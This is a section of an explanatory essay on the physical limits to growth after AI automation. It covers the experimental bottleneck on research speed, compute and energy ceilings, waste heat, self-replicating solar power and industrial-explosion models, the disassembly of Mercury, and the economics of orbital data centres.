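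One of Pinker's two replies was that Einstein was brilliant only at some things. He was often wrong about quantum physics, and in the 1950s he thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Speeding him up would produce the same mistakes sooner. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a single quantity, though a group of specialists would avoid much of this problem.

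Pinker's better reply was that experiments limit the speed of science. Faster thinking would not make particle accelerators, space probes or clinical trials produce data any sooner, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already admitted that his fast Einstein would have to wait for experimental results. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a month-long experiment would feel like 83 years.

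Waiting for experiments is a bottleneck that limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time in a field, the speedup is at most tenfold, and if it takes up half, at most twofold. Pinker's objection is therefore strongest in medicine, where trials take years, and much weaker in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers but still need time and chips.

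A tenfold gain would fall far short of omniscience. Ord ends his paper with nearly the same case, in which AI makes AI research ten times faster but the shape of the curve doesn't change, so each year brings a decade of progress. He thinks this alone could be dangerously fast, since governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to react to each new system.

To change the forecasts, the critics would have to show that some ceiling lies near the top of the human range. Heninger and Johnson argue this for a few tasks, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead, but they say that many others undoubtedly leave plenty of room above human ability. A machine could fail at long-range weather forecasting and still count as an ASI by the AI Futures Project's definition.

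## How far energy and computing could grow after automation

In March 2025, Forethought roughly estimated some of the limits on Ord's list. Setting aside laws, politics and other human constraints, it found that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude using the energy available on Earth, and by 32 using all the Sun's light. The dated forecasts all require far less growth, and none comes as close to assuming unlimited energy as this estimate does.

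| What improves | Room for growth | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | Catching up with the human brain (10⁵), then passing it (10⁴ to 10¹⁰) |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | Raising today's efficiency to Landauer's limit |
| Number of chips, powered on Earth | 10⁵ | A 100-fold larger share of a 3,000-fold larger energy supply |
| Number of chips, powered by the whole Sun | A further 10⁹ | Collectors all the way round the Sun |

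### The software estimate

Forethought estimates that a person needs about 10²⁴ FLOP of computing to learn, which is what a brain running at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does in 30 years. It assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, by repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in that model were as useful as one in a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computing to train as a person needs to learn. Software could then improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because a machine could learn from better data than people do and wouldn't have a brain's biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

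The extra four to ten orders of magnitude are the least well supported part of the estimate. They come from the opinions Davidson and Houlden collected, and the range spans a factor of a million. The first five orders of magnitude also look less secure than they did. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is about three times what all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in 300 days, so the real GPT-6 almost certainly used less compute. If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for a model as good as the one Forethought imagined, developers have already used up two of those five orders of magnitude.

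### Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase one bit is:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough to erase roughly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because its output has fewer bits than its input. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, and the original pair can't be recovered from the result. Forethought allows a little extra for intermediate steps and rounds up to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It assumes current chips do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so they could improve about three-million-fold. That figure is too high for an H100, which does about 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule and would therefore be seven orders of magnitude below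 the limit.

The 10 erasures are the doubtful step, because they cover the arithmetic but not the energy needed to fetch the numbers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists typical energy use for modern chips. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses over 500 times as much energy as the operation. Chips reuse each number to spread this energy over more operations, but Dettmers's complaint about moving data still applies to energy as much as to speed. Landauer's formula doesn't show how little energy the wiring could use.

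Forethought expects only about a 200-fold gain from today's kind of chip, a figure it takes from Epoch AI. The other four orders of magnitude would need a different technology. Reversible computing, in which the machine keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit because it doesn't erase information.

### Sunlight and waste heat

Forethought estimates that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. It supposes that this share could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now.

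A 3,000-fold increase in energy looks too high. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts (TW), or 3,500 gigawatts, of electricity on average, so 3,000 times as much would be over 10,000 TW. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce 6,000 TW. If "energy" includes fuel as well as electricity, the starting point is 18 TW, and the increase would need nine times the world's land. More efficient panels would reduce the land needed, and an error of less than tenfold matters little compared with the uncertainty about software.

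Heat is a more interesting limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives the Earth's effective temperature, as seen from space, as roughly 253 kelvins (−20 °C), which corresponds to about 118,000 TW of radiated power. Any extra heat warms the planet until it radiates that heat too.

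| Extra heat | Compared with today's energy use | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | The same | 0.01 °C |
| 180 TW | 10 times | 0.1 °C |
| 1,800 TW | 100 times | 1 °C |
| 10,000 TW | About 550 times | 5 °C |
| 54,000 TW | 3,000 times | 25 °C |

The real warming would probably be at least twice as large, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. It would also depend heavily on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground collect sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover. With fossil fuels, nuclear power and electricity beamed down from orbit, all of the energy released or delivered becomes added heat.

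Energy from those other sources would reach 1,800 TW in about 156 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in less than seven years if it doubled every year. Global waste heat is irrelevant to forecasts of the next decade, because a terawatt of AI data centres, more than 30 times what AI chips needed at the end of 2025, would directly warm the planet by about 0.0005 °C.

### How long the climb could take

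Multiplying the 100-fold increase in AI's share of energy by the 3,000-fold increase in energy supply gives a ceiling of 300,000 times AI's power use in early 2025. Reaching it would take about 18 doublings, but the ceiling can't be used to estimate how long each would take.

| Growth rate | Time to grow 300,000-fold |
|---|---|
| World electricity demand in 2025, 3% a year | 430 years |
| Recent trend in AI's power needs, 64% a year | 25 years |
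| Doubling every year | 18 years |
| Doubling every month | 18 months |

A 200-fold gain in chip efficiency would take about 16 years at the 40% annual improvement that EPRI uses, but 40 years at the 14% annual improvement between the H100 and Colossus 2.

### The industrial explosion

Yearly or monthly doublings would need factories that don't depend on human workers, because at present extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for a loop in which AI-controlled robots build factories, and the factories build more robots.

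Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an automated economy could grow. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and assumed that robots and chips replace the workers and that all output goes into building more capacity. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double about once a year. Including construction time makes the doubling time longer, but still well under two years. If people kept half the output for themselves, output would double every 20 months.

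Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's calculation, the best-developed model of an industrial explosion. He calculates a payback time for each industry, meaning how long it takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers need. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, the payback time is about 19 months for electricity, 19 days for steel and 10 days for computing. With factories running at emergency levels, output in this economy could double no faster than every 17 months, compared with 7 months using fossil fuels. Energy accounts for only part of the delay, because even if it were free, machine tools and steel would keep the doubling time above 5 months.

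The minerals would last through several doublings. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive ores wouldn't slow growth much. Binder also considers what would happen if robots couldn't do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

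Growth would start slowly because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. This slow start matters more for the dates of superintelligence than the later growth does. In *AI 2027* and in Aschenbrenner's main scenario, superintelligence follows automated AI research within about a year, so power stations built by robots would arrive too late to help.

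Binder assumes that AI will be able to run every mine, foundry and building site, and his tables can't show whether it will. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to this kind of growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that nobody should be highly confident, and listed physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

### Solar power that copies itself

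Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder asked how quickly a system could do this if every part had to last only a year.

His panel is a sheet of plastic film that a machine rolls out over the ground and fastens with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, generate the electricity, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts in a sunny place, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Matching the world's present energy use of 18 TW would take around 450,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Sweden, before allowing for losses in storage.

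The panels account for the smaller part of the system's payback time. Factories may be far from the sunniest land, so the system also needs aluminium cables on steel towers. For the night it needs batteries, which Binder would make from iron ore. A 1,000-kilometre power line and storage raise the payback time to about 10 days. Binder then adds the factories and the delays to the estimate.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
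|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build everything | 16 days |
| Also 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain | Up to about a month |

Building the system at 18 TW would take about 500 million tonnes of iron and 16 million tonnes of copper, well within known reserves. At 100 TW, it would need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, compared with reserves of 6.3 million, and more caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks a different perovskite could do without caesium. However, his figures are for building the system once. If the film lasts only a year, even a system that had stopped growing would need the same quantities again every year unless robots recycled the old film.

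These doubling times don't include the robots and chips. Binder says they need longer supply chains than solar film and could well limit growth. Some of the parts also aren't ready. Nobody produces this kind of double-layer perovskite cell at scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Anthropic's Claude helped with the design and estimated the size of the factories.

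The result is a maximum growth rate set by energy, and the economy could grow far more slowly. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, made the fair point that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Taking Mercury apart

Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude would require solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilisation might build them in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They were studying why nobody has seen aliens, and assumed only that AI and self-copying machines would become available within the next few millennia.

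Their raw material is the planet Mercury. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Electric launchers throw material into space, where it becomes mirrors and generators, and these beam power back to Mercury to run more launchers. The main assumptions are:

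- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, at 9 megajoules per kilogram;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- making the collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors could lift about 34 kilograms of material a second, enough in five years for around 680 more square kilometres. Six of these five-year rounds are enough to surround the Sun, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation finishes in 31 years.

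The timetable depends almost entirely on each round taking five years, a figure for which the paper gives no calculation. If each round took 50 years, the job would take about three centuries. Each round needs hundreds of times as many launchers, refineries and robots as the previous one, and the plan has no separate budget for making them.

Waste heat is an even bigger problem on Mercury than on Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, a large share of the Sun's output goes to Mercury towards the end of the planet's disassembly. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if all of the Sun's power turned to heat there, the surface would reach 97,000 kelvins. The most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 kelvins. Keeping the surface cooler means using less power, which slows the disassembly.

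| Highest surface temperature allowed | Minimum time to lift the whole planet |
|---|---|
| 4,000 kelvins | 53 years |
| 3,000 kelvins, where iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 2,000 kelvins, where they melt | 850 years |
| 1,000 kelvins | 14,000 years |

These times assume that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat. If only a tenth went into lifting, they could be up to nine times as long. The blog post also suggests making the mirrors lighter. If they were 100 times lighter, the swarm would need a hundredth of the planet and about a sixtieth of the energy, and the 850 years would shrink to 14. So the swarm may still be possible, even though the heat rules out dismantling Mercury in 31 years.

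### The half that forecasters skipped

Ajeya Cotra has suggested that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Denain and Ho quote her in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. Their objection is that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly asked how hard such technologies are to build. They want some researchers to take one technology at a time:

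1. Define it concretely, for example a probe that can copy itself in another star system.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

They admire Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering, but it includes no explicit assumptions about AI. Binder's solar system is the only public example they can think of that includes such assumptions.

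Even Binder leaves out most of the third step. He allows for "decades of engineering advances" before his system exists, but doesn't estimate how long AI researchers would need to make them. AI could speed up some of that work, but testing whether a plastic film survives a year in the sun takes a year, unless researchers trust an accelerated test.

Denain and Ho argue, against sceptics, that people can usefully analyse machines that don't exist yet. They cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. They admit to picking successes. Both examples also show how long it can take to get from a correct calculation to a working machine, and Denain and Ho want people to study how much AI would shorten that wait.

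### Data centres in orbit

Orbital data centres have had more of this kind of study, because companies want to start on them now. In October 2025, Musk calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW of AI computing each year. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes him as seeing a path to ten times that. SpaceX has since asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600, and Google proposes to launch satellites carrying AI chips as early as 2027.

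SpaceX's first design for a computing satellite, AI1, is 70 metres across and powers 120 kilowatts of computing. RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026) reports that the company plans for a new Texas factory to build a gigawatt's worth a year by late 2027. That would be more than 8,000 satellites a year, and Musk's 100 GW would take over 800,000.

A data centre in orbit can get more solar energy than one on the ground. A solar panel in an orbit that stays over the line between day and night collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The data centre also doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and it radiates its heat into space. Forethought estimated the cost of one gigawatt over five years.

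| Location | Launch price per kilogram | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas | | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, cautious case | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row, so even the optimistic case saves only about a fifth compared with the grid. Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought made the estimate. To reach $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to fly both stages of its Starship rocket about ten times each. By early 2026, it had reused one of the boosters but had not yet recovered an upper stage to fly again.

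In the vacuum of space, a data centre can shed heat only as infrared radiation, which is why RCR Wireless compares it to a thermos flask. The radiators needed are smaller than that comparison suggests. A panel at 20 °C that radiates from both sides sheds about 633 watts per square metre, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. An AI1 satellite would need about 190 square metres of panel, and a gigawatt would need about 1.6 square kilometres. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre radiators for a gigawatt could weigh about 5,700 tonnes, a third as much as the solar panels, but no radiator this light has flown on the necessary scale. With 1990s designs and launches at $250 per kilogram, cooling would add over $8 billion.

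Repairs and communications look harder. Nobody can replace a dead chip in orbit, and if 9% fail each year, 38% will have failed after five years. Links between distant satellites are far too slow for training a large model, so orbital data centres would mostly run trained models, at least at first. A commenter on the forum post of Forethought's analysis, *Will we really put data centers in space*, thinks it is generous to assume that chips fail no more often in space than on the ground, or that they are worthless after exactly five years. BCG, a consultancy, puts today's extra cost at 2.5 to 3 times and doubts that orbital data centres will ever compete on price.

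The number of launches is a bigger obstacle to Musk's 100 GW a year. At his figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, Starship would have to fly about 18 times a day. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 launches deliver 4 GW, and at that rate 100 GW would take about 75 launches a day. US regulators had approved 145 launches a year. Forethought therefore doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, although its fastest scenario reaches 100 GW by the end of 2030. The consultancy Bain thinks orbital computing could begin to grow in the early 2030s.

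Moving computing to orbit would make more power available, but it wouldn't produce more chips. If memory factories or ASML's machines limit the chip supply by then, each chip put in a satellite will leave one fewer for use on the ground.
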